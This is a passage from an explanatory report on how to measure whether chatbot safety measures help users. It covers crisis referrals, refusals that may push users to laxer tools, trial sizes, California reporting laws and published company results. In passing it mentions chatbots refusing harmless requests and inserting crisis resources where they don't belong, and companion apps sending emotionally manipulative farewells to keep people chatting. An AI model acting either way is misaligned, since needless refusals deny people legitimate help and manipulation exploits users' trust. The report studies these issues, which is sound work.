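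With suitable safeguards for people in crisis, a trial could randomly assign people who decline a first referral to one of three replies: the referral again, a question about barriers, or supportive conversation that returns to the referral later. Each group could receive its own link to a crisis text line, so that researchers could count contacts instead of relying on participants' memory. Researchers would also need to ask everyone how they were a day and a month later, because the supportive conversation might lead to fewer contacts but leave people safer.

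Some proposals would rely less on the person accepting a referral. With the warm handoff that researchers at Crisis Text Line want to test, a teenager would still have to agree to talk to a counselor, but wouldn't have to find a number, open another app or explain everything from the beginning. Counseling can also take place by text from the start. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes research on delivering crisis response planning to teenagers by text. This planning takes a single session and has good evidence in adults, but the research didn't compare it with a referral.

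In 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets users name a trusted person whom ChatGPT can contact if it detects a serious risk. Users therefore decide to accept help before a crisis, when that decision may be easier. But the feature protects only people who have set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. People who fear burdening others may also be the least likely to name anyone.

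## Whether restrictions send users to other tools

A refusal, warning or crisis referral can protect people only while they use the chatbot that provides it. The worry about displacement is that a strict chatbot may lose its riskiest users to a laxer one, which would improve the strict chatbot's safety record but could leave those users worse off.

Displacement does harm only if people leave because of the restriction, start using another tool, and are harmed more there than they would have been on the original tool without the restriction. I know of no study that has observed all three. Some researchers have estimated how people would choose between stricter and laxer chatbots, and others have studied what happened when a chatbot or one of its features suddenly became unavailable.

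### Estimating switching from votes

Kireyev and Vitorino fitted a discrete choice model to votes on LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A discrete choice model infers what people value from what they choose. Each option gets a score, V, and a higher score makes people more likely to choose it, though not certain to. In a common version, the chance that someone chooses A over B is

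e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Researchers estimate the scores that best fit people's actual choices. They can then change one option, for example by making a model refuse more often, and calculate how the choices would shift.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how refusals can affect which model people choose. Suppose a strong commercial model scores 1 and a weaker open model scores 0, so people choose the strong one 73 percent of the time. A refusal lowers a model's score by 3. The strong model refuses half of all risky prompts, and the open model answers them all. When the strong model refuses, people choose it only 12 percent of the time, so its share of all risky prompts falls to about 43 percent and people choose the weaker model more often. If a law made both models refuse the same prompts, refusals would lower both scores equally and the strong model's share would return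 to 73 percent.

This is the mechanism behind Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates that strict policies help weaker open models and that uniform rules could concentrate the market. Their model also covers whether people choose to write risky prompts at all.

In the invented example, if a tenth of all prompts are risky, the strong model's share of the whole market falls only from 73 to 70 percent. A company could therefore lose much of its risky traffic and see little change in its total usage.

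These market shares are simulated, however, and Kireyev and Vitorino did not observe anyone switching. In the website's main mode, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. People who vote against a refusal don't know which company's model refused when they vote, and they can't avoid that model on the next prompt. The simulated shares show what would happen if people chose chatbots the way they choose between two anonymous replies.

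Votes between two AI answers, including those Pasch analyzed, probably overstate how many people would switch tools after one refusal, because voters already have the other answer on the screen. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the user has to think of another tool, open it and type the request again. Votes on single prompts could also miss people who put up with several refusals and then leave for good. I would treat the votes as good evidence that refusals give people a reason to switch, but I wouldn't use them to estimate how many do.

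### People who already use several chatbots

Many users already know of another chatbot they could use. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults in June 2026, all recruited through Prolific, who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent named different main assistants for different kinds of task.

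ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent, but Claude's share for coding was 33 percent. People who already use one chatbot for code and another for other questions could easily try a third when both refuse. On average, users had heard of about six of the eight assistants in the survey, so most know of others they could try.

The survey doesn't show that people divide their tasks to avoid restrictions. They may just think Claude is better at coding. The other tool is often Gemini or ChatGPT, which have their own restrictions. About 20 percent had used Grok in the past month and 10 percent DeepSeek. The survey's eight assistants didn't include companion apps or models that people run on their own computers, which someone looking for fewer restrictions might well choose.

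Zou, who works at the company Profound, also asked people which assistant they turn to when their main one is unavailable. The paper describes this as a way to find out which products really compete, but doesn't give the figures. Those figures could help show where users go when an assistant refuses a request, although people may react differently to a refusal than to an outage.

Zou points out that a chatbot accumulates a user's conversation history, preferences and files, which makes it harder to leave. This should matter much less to someone who wants an answer to one refused question than to someone whose companion chatbot remembers two years of conversations. Restrictions on information are therefore probably easier to escape by switching tools than restrictions on relationships.

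### Blocked chatbots and removed features

Four well-known cases come closer to testing whether restrictions send users to other tools, because a company or government suddenly removed something people were using. None of the research on these cases measured harm on other tools, so the table covers only whether the research shows people leaving and where they went.

| What happened | Evidence of people leaving | Evidence of people arriving elsewhere |
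| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy blocked ChatGPT, April 2023 | They tried to get back in | None |
| Replika removed erotic role-play, early 2023 | Public protest, but no count of departures | None |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | None since the ban; some teenagers had quit over earlier filters | None |
| OpenAI removed, rerouted and retired GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026 | Posts about leaving, but no count of departures | Posts about alternatives |

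The best numbers come from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023, until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. The paper looked at Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and at use of the anonymity network Tor.

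On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points higher. Google measures search interest relative to its peak in a country during the period, so these points are not percentages of all searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by nearly 10 percent, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed.

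Interest in VPNs faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people had found a way back to ChatGPT, but some may have given up. Either way, the data show people trying to return to ChatGPT, not moving to other tools. Someone who gets back to ChatGPT through a VPN still meets its refusals and warnings. The researchers say Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but they didn't measure whether Italians moved to them. Both had launched only weeks earlier, so a similar block today might send many more people to a competitor.

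Evasion also makes the effects of a ban harder to measure. If a third of users get around a ban that lowers everyone else's output by 9 percent, the average fall is only 6 percent. *Beyond Code* (2025) deals with this by looking only at the first week, and finds that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers and a short-lived increase among less experienced ones. Neither result shows whether the ban made people safer.

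Since November 25, 2025, Character.AI has barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters its users create. This ban is closer to the safety question because it was meant to protect minors. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. The evidence is mostly TikTok activity, some of which may predate the ban.

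If many teenagers claim to be adults, the ban could backfire even if none of them leave Character.AI. The platform had given users aged 16 to 18 different permissions, such as a more limited choice of chat styles, and a 16-year-old who now claims to be 25 would lose those protections.

Some teenagers had already left over earlier restrictions. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one describes a filter that blocked even hugs, adding that "it got too irritating and I ended up quitting." Quitting counts as displacement only if the user moves to another chatbot, and the study doesn't count how many did. More often, teenagers wanted to cut down because they realized that the app was damaging their lives, and some gradually stopped using it after making friends. An irritating filter might help teenagers who already want to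 cut down.

Taking a companion away can also cause distress directly. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to be by or about teenagers. They found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent grief or distress. They recommend technical and emotional support for people who leave, including the ability to take their data with them. Letting people take their data seems humane, but it also removes one of the main obstacles to setting up the same companion on a less restrictive service.

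The GPT-4o case involved both safety measures and ordinary product changes. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after protests. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

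*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X. Only 2.3 percent of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or reaching GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent and 37 percent cited trust or the relationship.

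This suggests that attached users tend to fight for the tool they have before they look for another, but the posts can't show how many left. Wu cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to a worsening service, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). A protest hashtag collects complaints, and people who quietly moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting. Those who stayed posted about ten times each on average.

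Many protesters also objected to losing the choice of model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user writes, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Others had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and switching to a competitor's chatbot would not have recovered that effort.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day before its retirement. If these users had left, the company's overall figures would hardly have changed. They may still matter for safety, because people very attached to one model could be among the most vulnerable.

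There is even less research on Replika. I know of no data on how many people left after the company removed erotic role-play, where they went or how they fared there. The closure of another companion app, Soulmate AI, forced every user to leave, so it should have been more informative. The study of it that Wu cites instead examined how users understood the loss, which some experienced as a death.

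### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

A restriction can reduce harm overall even if it drives some people to a worse tool. In an invented example, 10,000 people use a chatbot, and without a restriction 1 percent, or 100 people, come to harm. With the restriction, the rate is 0.4 percent among those who stay and 3 percent among those who move to another tool.

| Share who move | Harmed on the original tool | Harmed on the other tool | Total harmed |
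| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| 23% | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| 40% | 24 | 120 | 144 |

The restriction breaks even when the total equals the original 100. If m is the share who move, this happens when

0.4 × (1 − m) + 3 × m = 1

which gives m = 0.6 / 2.6, or about 23 percent. If more people than that move, the restriction increases total harm.

The company sees only the second column, the number of people harmed on its own chatbot, which falls as the restriction drives more users away. If 40 percent of users move, that number falls by 76 percent, from 100 to 24, while the total number harmed rises by 44 percent.

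The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the other tool is. If 6 percent of the people who use it come to harm, the restriction does more harm than good once 11 percent of users move there. If only 1.5 percent come to harm, 55 percent of users would have to move. If the other tool is no more dangerous than the original was without the restriction, users who move can reduce the restriction's benefit but can't make it harmful overall. People who leave ChatGPT for a similarly careful competitor are therefore not much of a concern.

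Nobody has measured these four numbers for a real restriction. The closest thing to a count of people using other tools comes from the experiment with AI tutors, in which 15 percent of students also used another chatbot. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with the tutors' restrictions, and they were not a high-risk group.

The calculation also assumes that all users are equally likely to come to harm, but the concern about displacement is that the users most at risk will leave. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 users are determined to get what they want and the other 9,000 are casual. Without a restriction, 60 determined users and 40 casual users come to harm. The restriction drives away all the determined users and reduces the number of casual users harmed from 40 to 10.

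If the determined users are no worse off on the other tool, 60 of them still come to harm and the total falls from 100 to 70. The restriction does more harm than good only if more than 90 of them come to harm there, which would mean moving raised their risk by more than half. The restriction could then do more harm than good with only a tenth of users moving, well below the 23 percent in the simpler example.

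In this second example, a researcher who studied the laxer tool would find that at least 6 percent of the new arrivals came to harm, compared with 0.1 percent of those who stayed behind. Most of that difference could have existed before anyone moved, so a high rate of harm on a lax tool doesn't prove that the tool, or the restriction that sent people there, made them worse off.

### Friction and determined users

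Defenders of restrictions argue that a little inconvenience stops most people, even if determined users will find another tool. Someone who asks an idle question about making a weapon may not bother to install another model. Many refused users also reword their request in the same conversation, which takes less effort than switching tools.

Research on internet censorship offers an analogy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) summarizes a field experiment by Chen and Yang that gave randomly chosen internet users in China access to tools for getting around censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. It changed what they read and believed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use the tools. If many people ignore forbidden material even when they can easily reach it, small obstacles should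 deter many more.

In another study in the same summary, by contrast, people used circumvention tools more after China suddenly blocked Instagram. The results may differ because these people had lost something they already used and liked. If the same is true of chatbots, refusing something a company never offered would send few users to other tools, while removing a feature they use every day would send more. This is only a hypothesis, because political censorship is a very different kind of restriction, but it fits the rush for VPNs in Italy.

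Friction is also weaker for chatbots than for many other products. Getting around a national firewall takes special software, while most chatbot users have already tried another chatbot and can open it in a browser tab. Friction probably deters users most when the only less restrictive option is a model they must download and run themselves, and least when a popular free app will do what the first one refused.

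Some determined users are harmless. A novelist may try five chatbots to get a violent scene written, while a teenager in a suicidal crisis may act on impulse and give up at the first obstacle. Restrictions would then protect the teenager, who is at greater risk, and mostly inconvenience the novelist. But someone who has planned a crime for months is dangerous and would probably keep trying other tools. Researchers therefore have to measure separately, for each kind of harm, whether restrictions stop the people most likely to cause or suffer it.

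A company could test whether a new restriction sends users to other tools by first applying it to a random half of the eligible users. Researchers could record which other AI tools volunteers from both halves opened, then ask them all the same questions about harm some months later. The browser extension in the experiment that paid people to go without AI could recognize 36 services, so this recording is feasible on computers, though harder on phones.

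The researchers should compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other, including those who left for other tools. Comparing only those who stayed with those who left would repeat the problem in the second example, because those groups would have differed from the start. The trial would need about 11,000 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harm from 1 percent to 0.66 percent, as in the second row of the table. This design would be unacceptable for restrictions on instructions that could kill many people, but it would suit restrictions whose benefits are uncertain, such as rerouting emotional conversations.

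Researchers could gather evidence more easily from events that have already happened. Other companion apps could publish how many new users they gained around November 25, 2025, by age. A jump among 16- and 17-year-olds but not among 18- and 19-year-olds would suggest that Character.AI's ban led them to switch. Self-reported ages are unreliable, so research panels whose members' ages are already known would be a better source. Researchers could also use surveys like Zou's to ask people what they did the last time a chatbot refused them, with "nothing" as an answer option.

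## Measuring safety by what happens to users

If a restriction drives people at risk to another tool, the company's count of harmed users falls, even if those people end up worse off. Most common measures of chatbot safety can also improve while users end up worse off, because they record what the chatbot writes or what users think of it. A safety intervention works if fewer people come to harm than would have without it, counting people who left and people the intervention hurt.

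### How the usual measures mislead

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a chatbot declines. It rises when the chatbot declines more harmless requests, which prevents no harm, and when people keep asking after being refused. If a chatbot refuses someone's request for dangerous instructions four times and then answers, it has refused 80 percent of the requests, but the person still has the instructions. The rate can also fall while safety improves, for example when a chatbot replaces blunt refusals with safe general information.

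Chatbots almost always give a referral to people who say plainly that they are suicidal. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots with almost identical first replies behaved very differently once the user declined help. A company could still issue more referrals by responding to weaker signs of distress, which would reach more people in danger but also many with ordinary complaints, such as too much homework. Nepal and colleagues mention a recent argument that safety training can make chatbots less clinically helpful by making them insert crisis resources where they don't belong. People who see a hotline number every time they mention a bad day may also learn to ignore it, in which case referrals would rise while uptake fell.

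Average satisfaction can hide harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an update lowered this group's average rating from 4 to 1 out of 5 and raised everyone else's from 4.00 to 4.01, the overall average would still rise by about 0.005 points.

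Retention, the share of users who keep talking or come back, can rise because a chatbot manipulates people. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which emotionally manipulative farewell messages from companion apps kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. Retention can also fall for good reasons, such as when someone closes the chat to call a friend, but in the log this looks the same as giving up in frustration.

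Trust ratings are hard to interpret because more trust is good only when the chatbot is reliable. Warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence on them. If the chatbot is usually right, lower trust may lead people to reject good advice.

### When the chatbot knows the answer and the user doesn't

Even the accuracy of a chatbot's answers is a proxy for what users do with them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use.

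Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Some people left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on the chatbot's correct suggestions.

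Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a serious problem for audits of safety interventions because they mostly use scripted or simulated users. A chatbot could pass an audit with an excellent crisis reply that real people misread or ignore. The trial shows that people's decisions can be much worse than the replies they receive, although its participants were not really ill, the models are now old, and the researchers did not test a safety intervention.

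### Why refusals are hard to test

An A/B test of a refusal policy has to give one group the answers that the policy forbids. No result could justify doing that for a request about making a nerve agent.

Owners of apps built on another company's model can't run this test even for milder requests, because they can't make the model answer what it refuses. They can still test their own additions, such as a stricter filter, a banner or a crisis message, on a random half of users.

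Kireyev adds that an A/B test cannot measure past effects, such as how refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 affected users, or the effects of a competitor's current refusals. Where an A/B test is possible, Kireyev still prefers it for estimating a policy's effect on all users.

The ethical problem is smaller for borderline requests, which the same model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses by chance. A company could randomly assign these requests to be answered or refused, keeping the overall refusal rate the same. It could then compare what happens to users in the two groups. This would not work for the most dangerous requests, which a good model always refuses.

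### Designs that don't withhold protection

The simplest alternative is to compare wordings. Everyone who mentions suicide would get a crisis referral, but half would see only the number and half would also be asked what worries them about calling. This design can show which version leads more people to get help, but not whether either is better than no referral. It also needs more participants than a trial comparing a referral with no referral, because the effects of two wordings will usually differ less.

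In a staggered rollout, everyone gets a new feature, but in random order. A company might give it to a quarter of users each month and compare them with those still waiting. Companies often release features gradually anyway, as OpenAI did with Trusted Contact in May 2026. But the order must be random, because a company that launches first in one country can't separate the feature's effect from other differences between countries. Once the last group has the feature, the company has no one left to compare users with, so it can't detect harms that take longer to develop.

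Randomized encouragement is a good way to test optional features. Suppose a company invites a random half of its users to set up a trusted contact and leaves the other half to find the setting themselves. In the invited group, 30 percent set one up, compared with 10 percent of the others. Over the following year, 96 of every 10,000 invited users come to serious harm, compared with 100 among the others. For every 10,000 people invited, the invitation led 2,000 more to use the feature and prevented 4 cases of serious harm, so the feature prevented serious harm for about 1 in 500 of those extra users.

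This calculation assumes that the invitation works only through the feature. If thinking about which friend to name makes some people call that friend, the estimate is too high. The trial also needs more people than one that assigns the feature directly, about 25 times as many if the invitation leads only a fifth of users to use the feature.

Any of these designs can use follow-up surveys to learn what happened outside the chat. The main problem with these surveys is that many people don't answer. Only 41 percent answered in Koko's 2017 trial, and people who have been badly harmed may be the least able to reply. The groups being compared also need to get the same questions at the same time, because a message asking how someone is doing may itself help.

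Log methods such as RAW don't require experiments, and labeling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. RAW's published results cover whether people sent another message, not whether they came to harm. Kireyev notes that the method could be applied to other features of a reply that vary by chance, such as hedging. For example, a company could check whether people tap a crisis link more often when the chatbot happens to ask what is stopping them from getting help. The company would need a large log because chatbots rarely ask this.

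### How many users a trial needs

Serious harms are rare, so trials that measure them directly have to be enormous. Suppose a harm strikes 1 user in 10,000 during the study, and a company wants to detect a 20 percent fall, to 0.8 in 10,000. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rare outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

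n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the intervention and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00008, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.00018 / 0.0000000004, or about 3.5 million people per group.

The trial has to be so large because the harm is rare. With 3.5 million people in each group, about 350 would come to harm without the intervention and 280 with it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 25, so a true difference of 70 is large enough to detect reliably. With 350,000 people per group, the expected counts would be 35 and 28, a gap that chance could easily produce. Detecting a 10 percent fall in harm instead of a 20 percent fall would require about 15 million people per group.

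Only companies with tens of millions of users could realistically run such a trial. ChatGPT is big enough, because the trial's 7 million participants would be less than 1 percent of its weekly users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues put OpenAI's 0.15 percent at roughly 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. University researchers could design and oversee the trial, but they could not recruit enough people for it on Prolific.

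Even with enough users, the company also has to find out who came to harm. If it used a survey that 41 percent of people answered, it would need to enroll about 8.6 million people per group, and the result would still be doubtful if harmed people answered less often. Linking users to hospital or death records would solve much of this problem, but it would require the users' consent and the cooperation of health authorities.

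A trial can be much smaller if it enrolls only people at high risk or measures something more common. The first row of this table repeats the example above. The second assumes an invented 1 percent rate of harm among users who show signs of crisis. The third uses rates close to those in Koko's trial by its stricter count.

| What the trial measures | Without the intervention | With it | People per group |
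| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm among all users | 0.01% | 0.008% | 3.5 million |
| Serious harm among users in crisis | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Use of a crisis service after a referral | 16% | 20% | 1,440 |

It makes sense for a trial of crisis referrals to enroll people when the chatbot detects a crisis, since nobody else would see the referral. But this leaves out people whose distress the chatbot misses.

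Using software to count signs of crisis in later conversations can miss a real improvement in users' safety. OpenAI acknowledges that such a detector must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If 15 of 10,000 users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 113 people, of whom 13 or 14 are real cases. If the true number fell by a fifth, to 12, the detector would flag about 111. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1 to 1.03 percent from one year to the next would hide that improvement entirely.

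Random assignment prevents that mistake because the same detector measures both groups, but random assignment doesn't help if the intervention changes what people write. Users who find hotline messages irritating may stop mentioning suicide, and the detector would show an improvement.

### Intermediate outcomes

Most trials will therefore have to measure an intermediate outcome, something that happens before the harm. A good intermediate outcome records what a person did, not what the chatbot wrote, and there should be evidence that the action makes harm less likely. It should also be hard for a company to improve the measure without helping anyone. The number of taps on a crisis link doesn't meet this last requirement, because a bigger button gets more accidental taps. The number of conversations with a counselor that last several minutes is much harder to inflate.

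These outcomes would be defensible for each type of intervention:

| Intervention | Defensible intermediate outcome | How it could still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Whether the person got the dangerous information anywhere within a week | People with harmful aims have reasons to lie |
| Disclaimer | The share of final decisions that were right, counting good advice that people rejected | A few mistakes may do most of the damage |
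| Warning | Whether the person heard the other side of a quarrel before acting | Hearing it may change nothing |
| Crisis referral | A completed conversation with a counselor or another person who can help | People who needed persuading may benefit less |
| Access restriction | Distress, and total use of all chatbots, among everyone assigned to the restriction | People who resent the restriction may drop out of the study |

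Whether users contact a crisis line is the best-supported measure of safety, because research has found that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk. Whether users fail to find harmful instructions after a refusal is a weaker measure, because someone who can't find instructions for one method of harm may use another, or may never have intended harm.

### What California makes companies report

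The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, may produce the first large public dataset on crisis referrals. It defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots, so it may cover some general assistants.

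An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include crisis referrals, and the operator must publish its details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

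From July 1, 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year and the operator's protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts, responding to them, and preventing replies about suicide. By law, reports may include "only the information listed" and nothing that identifies users.

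SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make, but not how many people received them or called the hotline. If the number doubles, the chatbot may have gained users, become better at noticing distress, or started sending the hotline number to people who don't need it. If repeats count separately, an operator would report 11 referrals for one person if its chatbot recommends help again after each of the user's ten refusals, but only one if the chatbot stops after the first, and we couldn't tell from those counts which chatbot did more good.

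A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them. Those reports would at least have allowed a comparison between referrals and the apparent need for them. The same version required regular outside audits. The enacted law has neither provision. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but the Daily Journal notes that the law doesn't specify which methods are suitable.

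In September 2026, California passed a second law, which requires more evidence about children. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the new law replaces SB 243's specific rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Children will then be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

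The statute's text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes closer to measuring effects. Independent auditors must document the tests an operator ran to evaluate "the efficacy of the mitigations adopted." By 2028, operators must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests would provide evidence from users, but children who can find a crisis button may still not use it.

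The law doesn't define efficacy, so an operator could probably satisfy the auditor with simulated conversations. The first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each report. SB 243's reporting section is unchanged, so the published numbers will still be counts of referrals.

A staggered rollout would be a good way to test the new time limits. Before California law makes them compulsory in July 2027, an operator could introduce them for a random half of its users under 18, then compare sleep, distress and use of other chatbots in the two groups. After that date, the law will not allow a comparison group without the default limits. SB 243 already requires crisis referrals on companion chatbots, so the main legal option there is to compare different wordings.

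### What companies have measured

OpenAI has published more numbers than most companies on how its chatbot handles distress. In October 2025 it reported on a GPT-5 update it developed with more than 170 mental health experts. It compared the new model's replies with OpenAI's own definitions of desired behavior.

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | Desired replies in difficult test conversations, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by experts |
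| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

All three columns measure replies. The first is the most useful because it covers real conversations, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A 65 percent fall could mean that undesired replies went from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The experts also agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

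On two of the three topics, failures fell more in the test conversations than in real traffic. For psychosis and similar symptoms, they fell by 89 percent in the tests (from 73 to 8 percent) and by 65 percent in real traffic. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94 percent in the tests and by about 80 percent in real traffic. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the figures need not match. But if tests don't reliably predict how much a chatbot's replies will improve in practice, they are even less likely to predict how much better off its users will be.

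OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that give the model context about earlier warning signs. In long test conversations, safe replies improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Here too, OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended reply. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in people's preferences with or without the notes, but this is evidence about convenience, not safety.

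OpenAI's launch-day announcement of Trusted Contact includes no results for users. It says human reviewers aim to assess each alert in under an hour, but a fast alert helps only if the contact sees it and reaches the person. OpenAI could ask contacts a day later whether they saw the alert and reached the person. Few other interventions involve someone outside the conversation who could report what happened.

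Anthropic has published similar tests of replies, reporting in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of its longer test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors before the ban began, so the announcement could not include evidence of how the ban affected teenagers.

Outside researchers are making tests of chatbot replies more rigorous. Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, checked the public benchmark VERA-MH. It scores chatbots on whether they notice a risk of suicide, ask about it, guide the person to human care, stay supportive and respect the limits of AI. Clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, and their ratings agreed well (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).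 An AI judge's ratings matched the clinicians' consensus about as closely (0.81).

VERA-MH is a better proxy of safety than the referral rate because a chatbot can lose points for repeating itself, overwhelming the user with resources or raising an alarm when there is no risk. But clinicians' agreement on what a good reply looks like doesn't show that such replies keep people safe. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

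### The ethics of finding out

Research ethics helps explain why so many studies examine replies. Nepal and colleagues did not need ethics board approval because their audit had no human participants, and Bentley and colleagues' study did not count as human subjects research either. Researchers who follow people after a crisis must first consider participants' consent and safety, and they need a plan for anyone in immediate danger.

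Consent is especially difficult in a crisis. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, argues that people who reach out in distress may be unable to read or fully understand a platform's terms of service. A company could instead ask users in advance, when they are calm, whether they would join research on crisis messages. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone, but that is a reasonable limitation to accept for meaningful consent.

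People can react angrily when they feel that a company has experimented on them, as they did with Koko. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that the service had used the AI model GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. This was separate from Koko's trials of crisis referrals. Morris said that people had rated these messages higher than messages written by humans alone, but that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped. Neville writes that Koko had not obtained informed consent and that there was a public outcry.

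People objected to the secrecy as much as to the AI. Secrecy can also hurt people who never took part, because some may avoid crisis services altogether if they suspect hidden experiments. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis line if they knew it relied on automated technology.

Measuring outcomes carries a privacy risk too. To count how many people reach a crisis line, a chatbot company and the crisis line would have to share some data. In 2022, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing anonymized conversations with a for-profit spin-off after a backlash. A trial could limit the risk by having the crisis line report only the total number of contacts from each group.

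If there is good reason to think a referral helps, a company shouldn't deny it to half the people in crisis just to measure how much. But it could randomly assign replies to people who have already declined a referral. Nobody knows which reply is best at that point, so testing the ones clinicians disagree about would not deny anyone a treatment known to work.

Defenders of trials add that using an untested intervention is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group. Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots stopped making referrals sooner. Large numbers of people received this new behavior without being asked, and nobody knows whether it helped them. A randomized trial would have exposed fewer people to the change at first and could have shown whether it helped.

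Critics can reply that a company that releases what it believes is best treats its users differently from one that deliberately gives some of them something worse. This is a good argument against testing a version the company expects to fail, but a weak one when the company does not know which version is better, because calling one version an improvement does not make it safer.

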